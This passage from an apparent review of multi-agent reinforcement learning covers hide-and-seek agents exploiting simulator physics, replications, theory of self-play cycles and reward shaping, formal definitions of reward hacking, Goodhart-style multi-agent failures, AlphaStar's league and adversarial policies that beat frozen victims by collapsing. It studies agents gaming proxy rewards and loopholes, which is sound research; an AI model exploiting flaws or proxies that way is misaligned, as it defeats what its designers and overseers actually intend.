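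The hiders also found a way to remove ramps permanently. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, the simulator's contact physics let it slip through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. This is a clear loophole, because the wall was less solid than the designers believed. The reward was as intended, and the hiders had the same goal as in ordinary ramp defence.

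OpenAI's account describes a similar trick by the seekers, who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. Box surfing is clearly a loophole, because it would be impossible with a real crate. The ramp trick is less clearly one, because ramps are there to help seekers over walls, and a skateboarder gets into the air in much the same way. It counts as a loophole to the extent that the simulator gave the seekers more lift than a real ramp would.

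### What a collection of anecdotes can show

The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts, some with details that the original authors added. The cases are mostly surprises that came up while people were working on something else, rather than tests staged to find out whether a model will misbehave.

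Such a collection can establish that these exploits happen, since one well-documented case of a ramp going through a wall proves that learning agents can find flaws in contact physics that their designers missed. First-hand accounts can also explain the mechanism and how the researchers noticed it, which published papers often leave out. When similar exploits turn up in unrelated projects, they are unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's code. For example, a simulated humanoid learned to glide on its hips with its feet off the ground, and an earlier experiment with a different method produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved on its back.

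The collection doesn't support the conclusion Dharna and colleagues draw from this pair of cases, that AI agents are routinely inventive and sometimes mischievous. Researchers submit the runs that surprised them, not the ones in which agents learned what was intended. Without knowing how many projects the 26 exploits came from, we can't tell whether such exploits are common or rare. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the projects first and then inspect every run. Even the main hide-and-seek result rests on three independent training runs, too few to estimate how often box surfing would appear.

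Details can also change when people retell a story. Dharna and colleagues describe the escaping hiders as carrying a wall, whereas Baker and colleagues mention boxes. The difference doesn't matter here, but small details like this can decide whether a case counts as a loophole.

### Repeating the experiment

Other groups have tried to reproduce these strategies in their own environments. Mei and colleagues kept the original settings and reproduced the first four. Others changed much more, and some of those changes make their results hard to interpret.

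Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly. Flight would have made ramps pointless, so the hiders had to close doors and windows with movable props. Training went through four levels of increasing difficulty. After about 2.3 million time steps, the hiders had learned to run away and then to shut themselves in. In a comparison run without the levels, they had learned only to run away by 3.3 million steps.

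Kamal and colleagues present this as a faster route to the same strategies, but they rewarded the hiders for each opening they closed. In the original game, no reward term depended on doors or boxes, and the result was interesting because the hiders built shelters anyway. When hiders earn points for closing windows, we learn little about whether competition alone would have led them to do so.

Their speed comparison also mixes up units. They compare their 2.3 million steps with 25 million steps for OpenAI's agents, but the original figure is 25 million games, or 6 billion steps at 240 steps per game. The gap is therefore far larger than they claim, and the easier task and the extra reward could account for much of it. The study is more informative about loopholes. Its seekers sometimes passed through walls when something hit them at high speed, and its hiders wedged themselves into corners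 of the boundary to avoid the penalty for collisions. A different team using a different simulated world therefore had the same general problem with walls that were not fully solid.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, kept the reward the same and changed where the games began. They illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player gets a point only for winning *n* rounds in a row, and any other result ends the game with nothing for either side. When *n* is ten and both players choose at random, the first player wins about once in 59,000 games, so a learner that always starts at round one almost never encounters the reward. A learner that can start at round ten quickly learns the value of winning that round, and can then practise round nine, and so on back to the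 first. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to *n* instead of exponentially.

Dragging a ramp to a fort, climbing it and dropping inside is a similar chain, in which almost all of the reward comes at the end. The method therefore saves states from earlier games and restarts from the ones where there seems to be most to learn. It gives each saved state *s* the weight

*w*(*s*) = α(Δ*V*(*s*))² + Var(*V*₁(*s*), −*V*₂(*s*)).

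Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two sides' estimates of their future reward, and Δ*V* is the average change in these estimates since the last check, after reversing the sign of *V*₂. The constant α sets how much that change counts. The second term measures how much the two estimates disagree. With opposed rewards, one side's expected gain should equal the other's expected loss, so if they don't match, at least one estimate is wrong. While the hiders were learning to build, for instance, states with a hider close to a box got high weights.

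In the quadrant environment, this method produced all four strategies with half as many samples as ordinary self-play with the same underlying algorithm. Together with the batch-size results, this suggests that the original experiment needed so many games more because the agents rarely stumbled on useful sequences than because the strategies are complicated. Yi Wu also co-authored this paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation either.

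Strategies emerged in the fewest rounds in the October 2026 study *AgentGarten*, in which pretrained agents built shelters by round 4 and used ramps by round 10. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it began with no written lessons from earlier games. The hider prepared the scene, and then the seeker took its turn. In one game a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

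The abstract of *AgentGarten* compares "just 4 rounds" with millions for conventional reinforcement learning, although the study warns against such a comparison. The units differ, since each round consists of five games and four rounds are therefore 20 games. The count also excludes what GPT-6 Astra had learned before its first game. Its training data may well have included descriptions of OpenAI's experiment, which had been public for seven years.

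The two kinds of agent also learn differently from a single game. The 2019 agents learned from batches of thousands of games, so each game changed the network's parameters only slightly. A pretrained agent can look at one failed jump, work out that the ramp was too far away and write this down for the next round. The milestones in *AgentGarten* mark when a behaviour appeared in one recorded run, while those in Baker and colleagues' study mark changes in average behaviour over three long runs.

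In both studies, hiders built shelters before seekers used ramps. In 2019, this was because ramps became useful only once there were forts to get into. The pretrained seekers may have started using ramps for the same reason, but they might also have needed ten rounds just to learn how to carry a ramp and place it properly. Telling these explanations apart would require giving some seekers the same practice against hiders that never build.

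## What theory says about rewards and strategies

We can't tell from experiments with one game whether learners would also push each other towards new strategies in other games, or what a different reward would do in those games. Theorists derive what must follow from stated assumptions about the game and the learners.

### Why a second learner adds problems

Leibo and colleagues begin their argument for autocurricula with a person playing alone on a 19 by 19 Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones claim territory and block black's expansion, turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

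To teach more to a lone agent in a fixed world, researchers have to keep building new environments, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". A learning opponent removes this bottleneck because each change in its strategy can change which policy is best for the agent. A learning opponent also helps with exploration. A lone agent normally has to try actions that look worse than its current choice in case they turn out better. Against a changing opponent, even an agent that always chooses the action that looks best keeps encountering unfamiliar situations, as the seekers did when the hiders first built forts.

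The argument depends on several conditions:

- One agent's new strategy must change another agent's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing is best whatever the other suspect does, so neither player ever gives the other a new problem.
- The learner must be able to find the new reply. Deciding to get over a wall is one thing, and carrying it out through a long series of small movements is another.
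- The game must have a large supply of strategies. With only a few, the players soon settle into an equilibrium.
- The sequence must not lead back to where it started.

A group can also create new problems for itself by solving old ones. Suppose several fishing crews share a lake and each gains by taking more than its share. They may agree to punish any crew that overfishes, but punishing takes effort, and each crew would rather leave it to the others, which is a second social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving social dilemmas creates new ones in general, though they list the formal proof as an open question.

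Their paper is a manifesto and reports no new experiment. They claim that interacting learners sometimes produce a growing sequence of challenges, but concede that the sequence may repeat itself. They suggest that humans escape such cycles because of an exceptionally long cultural memory, which is a conjecture about evolution rather than a result about algorithms.

### When adaptation goes in circles

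To analyse the circles mathematically, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-player game by a function φ(*v*, *w*), which gives the result when agent *v* plays agent *w*. A positive number means that *v* wins, and φ(*v*, *w*) = −φ(*w*, *v*) because one agent's gain is the other's loss.

A game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* and the result is simply the difference in ratings:

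φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor also does better against every other opponent. A game is cyclic if every agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so any win comes with losses elsewhere. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

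An invented example with three agents shows how the two parts combine. A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Averaging each agent's results, with a zero for playing itself, gives A a rating of 1, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −1. Based on ratings alone, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and C should lose to A by 2. In each pairing, the actual result is 3 points better for the first-named agent, and those 3 points are the cyclic part.

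A learner that starts as C and always switches to whichever agent beats its latest version becomes B, then A, gaining one rating point each time. C beats A, so the learner then switches back to C and loses two points. Each new version beat the one before it, but after three steps the learner is no stronger than when it started.

Self-play relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too. Where this holds, self-play works well because the learner plays a copy of itself, so its chance of winning is always close to 50%, where results are most sensitive to small improvements. In the Elo model used to rate chess players, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, and it is steepest when the players are equal. At a 99% chance of winning, the curve is about 25 times flatter than at 50%, so a small improvement barely changes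 the results and the learner gets almost no signal.

Small updates don't prevent cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues construct a game in which each agent is a point on a disc and agent *v*'s result against agent *w* is φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. An agent beats opponents on one side of the line through it and the disc's centre, and loses to those on the other. A learner that keeps improving against its own latest version travels round the disc, while its average result against all agents stays at zero.

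This also explains why forgetting a strategy is harmful in a cyclic game, where that strategy will soon work again. In other games, forgetting can be harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences from human play and later dropped some of them for new variations. If the new variations are better against every opponent, the program loses nothing by forgetting the old ones.

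When no single agent is best, Balduzzi and colleagues propose improving a whole population of agents. They tested this on a version of Colonel Blotto in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. With the same amount of training, the final agent from self-play did worse than the populations produced by three other methods. But the collection of all the agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed two of the three. In this game, then, much of the problem with self-play was that earlier agents were discarded. In the other game they tested, self-play came last even when the earlier agents were kept.

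Most real games seem to mix the two parts. *A-PSRO* (2023) cites work that compares their shape to a spinning top, with skill along the vertical axis and cycles around it, and notes that learners that follow the gradient often get stuck in the cycles. Chess and rock-paper-scissors both have opposed rewards, so knowing that a game has them is not enough to predict whether self-play will make progress.

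### How a little shared reward changes a game

Designers can also change the reward structure itself, for example by giving each agent some of the other's reward to discourage selfish behaviour. A prisoner's dilemma shows how this can go wrong. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. With reward sharing, each player receives (1 − *a*) times its own payoff plus *a* times the other's. Setting *a* = 0 gives the original game, and setting *a* = 0.5 gives a fully shared reward, where each player receives half of the total.

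When both do the same thing, their payoffs are equal and mixing changes nothing. A lone defector now receives 5(1 − *a*) and the lone cooperator 5*a*. There are two comparisons to make:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5 − 5*a*. Cooperating is better when *a* > 0.4.
- Against a defector, cooperating gives 5*a* and defecting gives 1. Cooperating is better when *a* > 0.2.

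Below 0.2, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both players defect. Above 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Between the two values, a player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

| *a* | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both defect |
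| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Both defect |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Both cooperate |

At *a* = 0.3, one player exploits the other by defecting while the other cooperates, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. The cooperator's reward would fall from 1.5 to 1 if it defected too, yet its original payoff is 0, compared with 1 when both defected. The players' total original payoff has risen from 2 to 5, so a designer who monitors only the total would consider the change a success. But if the designer cares about the worse-off player, adding a small amount of shared reward has created an unwanted equilibrium.

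There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each cooperates with probability *p*, chosen so that the other is indifferent between its two actions:

3*p* + 5*a*(1 − *p*) = (5 − 5*a*)*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 5*a* − 1.

At *a* = 0.3, each player cooperates half the time. In self-play with one shared network, players that receive the same observations follow the same policy. They can't settle into the roles of exploiter and exploited, so the only equilibrium they can reach is the random one. The average total is then 4.5, and both players defect in a quarter of the games.

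The effect depends on the payoffs. With the prison sentences from Murphy's version of the dilemma, the two thresholds are the same but reversed. Staying silent is the better reply to a silent partner once *a* exceeds 0.2, but to a confessing partner only once *a* exceeds 0.4. At *a* = 0.3, both staying silent and both confessing are equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt. The same value of *a* can therefore produce exploitation in one prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem in another, even though both games rank the outcomes in the same order.

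These results hold for a single round between players who know the payoffs. Agents in a Markov game interact repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier actions, which can create additional equilibria.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

Mixing rewards is meant to change the game. With reward shaping, designers usually want the opposite, a hint that speeds up learning but leaves the goal as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this works for a single agent if the hint comes from scores Φ(*s*) for the states, as in the scheme that Murphy describes. The scores are called potentials, and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns the extra reward

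*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ must be the agent's own discount factor. Over a whole run from the starting state *s*₀, the return becomes

Σ γʲ(*r*ⱼ + γΦ(*s*ⱼ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ⱼ)) = Σ γʲ*r*ⱼ − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential after the first cancels, though in a game that ends, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Only Φ(*s*₀) remains, which the agent can't influence, so every policy loses the same amount.

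A bonus that is not potential-based carries no such guarantee unless the designers know more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no deduction for moving away. A potential-based bonus would have deducted as much for moving away as it had added for getting closer.

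Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the policies of all the other agents are held fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every policy. Shaping therefore doesn't change any agent's best reply, so the equilibria stay the same too. The argument applies to each agent separately, so it holds however many of them receive a bonus. It assumes that the potentials stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, consider potentials that change.

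The proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping can affect this. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that the action leads to. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect on such a learner as adding the potentials to its initial Q-values. A lone Q-learner that explores enough will eventually correct bad initial estimates. When several agents learn together, however, one agent's initial estimates affect what it tries first and therefore what the others experience and learn, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium.

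Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two agents that receive the same reward. The first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, the first agent takes the safe path. In the other two, it takes the risky path and both agents match on one of the two actions. Failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could switch to the safe path.

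| Extra reward | What the agents learned over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 10, about 72% of the time |
| Potential-based, encouraging a match | The best outcome every time |
| Potential-based, encouraging a mismatch | The safe path, worth 9 |
| Not potential-based, encouraging a mismatch | The mismatch, worth −10 |

Without shaping, the agents sometimes missed the best outcome, probably because early in training they match only by chance. They get 10 half the time and −10 the other half, which averages 0, so the safe 9 looks far better. A good hint got them past this stage. A bad hint moved them from the best equilibrium to a slightly worse one, but it could not make them settle on the mismatch, even though that state had the highest potential.

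In the last row, the agents received plain bonuses of 10 for entering the risky path and 30 for reaching the mismatch, with nothing taken back afterwards. They also received 5 for the starting state, which is the same on every path. Mismatching therefore earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe path. The bonuses created an equilibrium that the original game did not have, and the agents learned to play it.

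Potential-based shaping creates no new equilibria, which rules out one source of unintended strategies. The game's existing equilibria remain, including any bad ones, and a poorly chosen shaping reward can steer agents towards them.

### When a reward is hackable

Shaping theory assumes that the original reward is right. Often the designers can write down only a proxy, a stand-in for what they really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise one. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and *J*₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

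*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more in total. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can then give the same score to plans of different value, or different scores to plans of equal value, but it can't reverse the order of two plans.

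This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.5 against 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. To see why, consider how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither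 gives all policies the same value, some small shift in the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can randomise freely can make that shift. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because such sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction.

For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, some proxy reward is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit counts as a correction to the original result.

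The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even if no learner would find them. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score low on its proxy and very high on human values, but that mismatch is no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding definition, which starts from an existing policy, such as normal human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, as average speed does with short commutes. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this as one of its definitions and proves that its method of correcting a proxy satisfies it.

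Both definitions assume a fixed environment, so they don't account for other agents adapting. A robot working alone in a warehouse can be rewarded for its own deliveries without risk, because those are the only deliveries. Suppose instead that it takes the longer route while nine other robots use the short aisle from the earlier example. If it joins them, its own trip falls from 52 seconds to 50, but everyone else's rises from 45 to 50, and the average rises from 45.7 to 50. The proxy has become hackable, although the reward and the building haven't changed. Applying the definition requires fixing the other robots' policies, and the result may no longer hold once they learn something new.

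The definition also doesn't cover bad outcomes that occur when every agent's reward is as intended. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's reward is its real payoff, so the proxy and true rewards are identical and can't be hackable. Both players still defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating.

### Failures that need several optimisers

Economists call the general problem with proxies Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as *G* = *M* + ξ, where *M* is the metric that an agent optimises and ξ is the difference between the goal and the metric. In the strong form of the law, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the agent increases the metric. Whether this happens depends on how the difference behaves at extreme values of the metric.

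With several agents, the discrepancy can depend on what the others do. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well harms its own outcome because of the actions of others. He describes five ways this can happen.

In accidental steering, agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would have reached alone. In one of Manheim's toy models, agent *i* controls a quantity *x*ᵢ and uses it as its metric. The agent's goal rises with the sum of all the quantities up to a threshold *T* and turns sharply negative beyond it. Suppose five fishing fleets each catch 20 tonnes from a stock that can sustain 100. If we ignore a constant in the model, the goal equals 100. If each fleet then catches one tonne more, its metric rises by 5%, but the total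 reaches 105 and the goal drops to −105, which no fleet could have predicted from its own figures.

In a coordination failure, agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. For example, scientists who all want more research done may spend so much effort competing for a fixed pool of grants that less research gets done. This resembles the jam in the warehouse aisle.

Adversarial optimisation requires one agent to understand how another optimises. Manheim gives the example of electricity markets that set prices with a known formula, where the energy company Enron could legally raise prices by timing its plants' maintenance closures. One of his models shows that an opponent may need very little influence. A victim selects situations with a high value of *G* + *X*, where *G* is its real goal and *X* is noise that averages zero. The opponent multiplies its own goal by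 *X* and uses the product as its metric. Over all situations, this product is uncorrelated with the opponent's goal because *X* averages zero. But the victim's selection favours situations where *X* is large, so *X* is mostly positive among them, and a higher product tends to mean more of what the opponent wants.

The other two failures involve interference. In one, an opponent feeds the victim false data, as traders do when they place orders they intend to cancel, or hides true data. In the other, the opponent takes control of the system the victim runs on and directly changes the victim's reward or output.

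Manheim's models show that such failures are possible under simple assumptions, but not how often they occur among learning agents. Most of his real examples come from finance and human institutions. His definition also covers only agents that harm themselves, so it excludes seekers that gain from a flaw in the simulator, even if the designers did not want that result.

Recent theoretical work has mostly refined the single-agent case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. It also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capability can improve on the status quo using a modest proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on contract theory, the economics of paying people whose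 work can only be partly observed. It treats an AI agent like a worker who shifts effort towards the tasks an employer measures. However, it models a designer and an agent rather than several agents learning from one another.

Results about one agent don't always carry over to a group. In the fishing example, a limit of 20 tonnes per fleet is safe for five fleets but not six, which could catch 120 tonnes in total. A cap on each agent therefore has to depend on the number of agents, which a proof about a single agent doesn't account for. Manheim similarly points out that methods that deliberately stop short of the maximum can keep an agent from over-optimising, but don't protect it from other agents that exploit it.

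### Rules nobody wrote down

All these results assume that the game is fully specified. To find an equilibrium or check whether a proxy is hackable, the analyst has to know which actions exist and what they lead to. A natural description of hide-and-seek would have included the rule that a box moves only when an agent on the floor pushes or drags it. Under that rule, seekers had no way in once the ramps were locked, and a correct analysis would have treated ramp defence as the final stage of the contest. But from the first episode, the simulator also allowed box surfing, in which an agent moves a box while standing on it, and nobody had included this action in a description of the game.

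One can try to avoid the problem by estimating the game from the results of trained agents, as Balduzzi and colleagues do. They point out that a table of results covers only the agents somebody has trained. If those agents play only rock or paper, paper looks like the best strategy because the table includes no agent that plays scissors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* comes closest to a theory of loopholes. It treats errors in a world model, such as a simulator, and errors in a reward within one framework. For sufficiently large sets of policies, it gives an impossibility result like that of Skalse and colleagues. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues could guarantee that a useful safe proxy exists, but the paper has no matching guarantee for imperfect models. A designer can conclude that a simulator that differs from reality is likely to be exploitable somewhere, but the theorem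 does not identify where.

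## Experiments with opposed rewards

Hide-and-seek is only one game, and in theory competition can just as easily leave agents cycling through the same strategies without improving. But agents trained with opposed rewards also became very skilled at simulated wrestling, the video game StarCraft II and the board game Go. In wrestling and Go, researchers then trained new agents solely to beat the successful ones. The new agents often won by playing in ways that were generally poor but exploited their opponents' specific weaknesses.

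### Wrestling with a temporary bonus

Two years before hide-and-seek, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used the same physics program for four contests between two simulated bodies, either humanoids or four-legged "ants":

- In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring.
- In Run to Goal, the agents face each other, and each tries to be first to the line behind its opponent.
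- In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to keep a runner from reaching a line.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

The winner normally gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. The rewards are not strictly zero-sum, since a draw in Sumo gives both agents −1,000.

With this reward alone, learning hardly gets started, because a humanoid that moves at random can't even stay upright, let alone kick a ball past a goalkeeper. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a movement bonus *s*ₜ at every step, for things like standing up and moving towards the goal, and then phased it out:

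*r*ₜ = αₜ*s*ₜ + (1 − αₜ)*R*

Here *R* is the reward for the result of a game, given only at the last step. The factor αₜ falls steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 in Kick and Defend), typically the first 10–15% of a run.

The agents learned many behaviors that no term in the bonus specifically rewarded. In You Shall Not Pass, blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners eventually learned to duck. One sumo wrestler charged at its opponent, which stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the goalkeeper.

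Other agents kept the bonus throughout training. In Sumo, these agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. They lost clearly to agents whose bonus had ended.

A short calculation suggests why the wrestlers stopped fighting. A humanoid that stands in the centre of the ring earns up to 5 points a step, ignoring small deductions for effort. With the discount factor of 0.995, an endless run of such steps is worth 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000 points, the same as winning immediately. If the match ends in a draw after 500 steps, standing throughout is worth about 918 points, minus 82 for the draw. That is only about 160 points less than an immediate win. Without the bonus, the difference would be more than 1,000 points. The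 reward is misspecified in the same way as the one that led the soccer player to keep tapping the ball.

A temporary bonus may still influence the agents' final strategies. *CompetEvo* (2024), which uses similar contests, recommends a warm-up phase partly because a spider-shaped agent in Run to Goal could otherwise learn to jump over its opponent. The designers considered this undesirable because they wanted physical confrontation, although jumping is an effective way to reach the line. Bansal and colleagues also kept two permanent bonuses for the goalkeeper, 500 points for touching the ball and 500 for still standing at the end of a successful defence, because these made its play look more realistic.

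Some of the skill learned in sumo carried over to a new situation. Bansal and colleagues put a sumo humanoid in a simulated wind with no opponent and no further training. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo skill transferred better than the hide-and-seek agents' building skills did, but the walker had never had to withstand a push. Practice with random pushes might have helped the walker as much as an opponent helped the sumo humanoid.

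The choice of practice opponents also mattered. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents at random from earlier versions, and in Sumo they compared several ways of doing so. Humanoids that practised against the newer half of past versions won 63% of their games against the other variants. Those that used the whole history won 35%, and those that used only the latest version won 25%. For ants, the whole history worked best. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over at once, so its opponent learns nothing.

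After very long training, agents could also specialize against their own opponent and do poorly against agents from a separate run. Training three policies in a pool, with opponents drawn from all three, significantly improved the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) took the idea of a pool much further. StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, without seeing everything the opponent does. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, got 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

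Some of AlphaStar's strategies came from human players rather than from competition. The agents first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they were penalized for departing from this imitation policy, and in some games they got extra reward for following a human's order of construction. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it rarely learns to use aircraft well by trial and error. In a simplified test, agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method.

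Plain self-play also led to forgetting, its known weakness. Suppose one version of the agent attacks very early, and the next version learns to keep a few guards at home. Early attacks now fail, so self-play soon stops producing them. The guards then waste resources, and each update makes the agent a little less likely to build them. Eventually an early attack would work again, but the agent no longer plays an opponent that tries one.

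Vinyals and colleagues measured such forgetting by the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble.

| Practice opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

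Plain self-play had a rating almost as high as the best method's, but typically at least one past version beat it more often than not.

The full system trained twelve agents at once in what Vinyals and colleagues call a league. At intervals, a frozen copy of each agent joined the league as a permanent opponent, and after 44 days there were almost 900 of these. The twelve agents had three different jobs:

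- **Main agents** (three, one for each of the game's races) had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The other 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past agents that had specialised in beating them.
- **Main exploiters** (three) played only against the main agents. An exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games could practise on older, easier versions first. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, its copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation policy.
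- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that would beat the entire league. They also started again from time to time, but not after every copy.

An exploiter may have only one trick, which any prepared opponent could stop, but if the trick works against a main agent, the main agent has to learn to stop it.

For this to happen, the main agent has to meet the trick often enough. The league therefore chose opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and a larger *p* favours difficult opponents more strongly. Suppose an agent beats 899 opponents 90% of the time and always loses to one other. If all opponents were equally likely, it would meet the one it always loses to in 0.1% of its games, and those losses would barely affect its average win rate. With *p* = 1, it meets that opponent in 1.1% of games, and with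 *p* = 2, in 10%.

Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. However, the test opponents included exploiters from the full league, so agents that had trained with exploiters faced a familiar type of opponent.

On the public game server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so people could not prepare for it or play the same agent repeatedly to find a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later system that gives its exploiters specific goals, and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. This result suggests that AlphaStar's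 exploiters may have missed some weaknesses.

### Winning by falling over

To find out how robust an agent is, researchers can freeze it and train a new agent, the attacker, whose only reward comes from beating it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using trained agents that Bansal and colleagues had published. Because the frozen agent, or victim, no longer learns, the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not the internals of its network.

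Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner fell over too, without any contact between them. The attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

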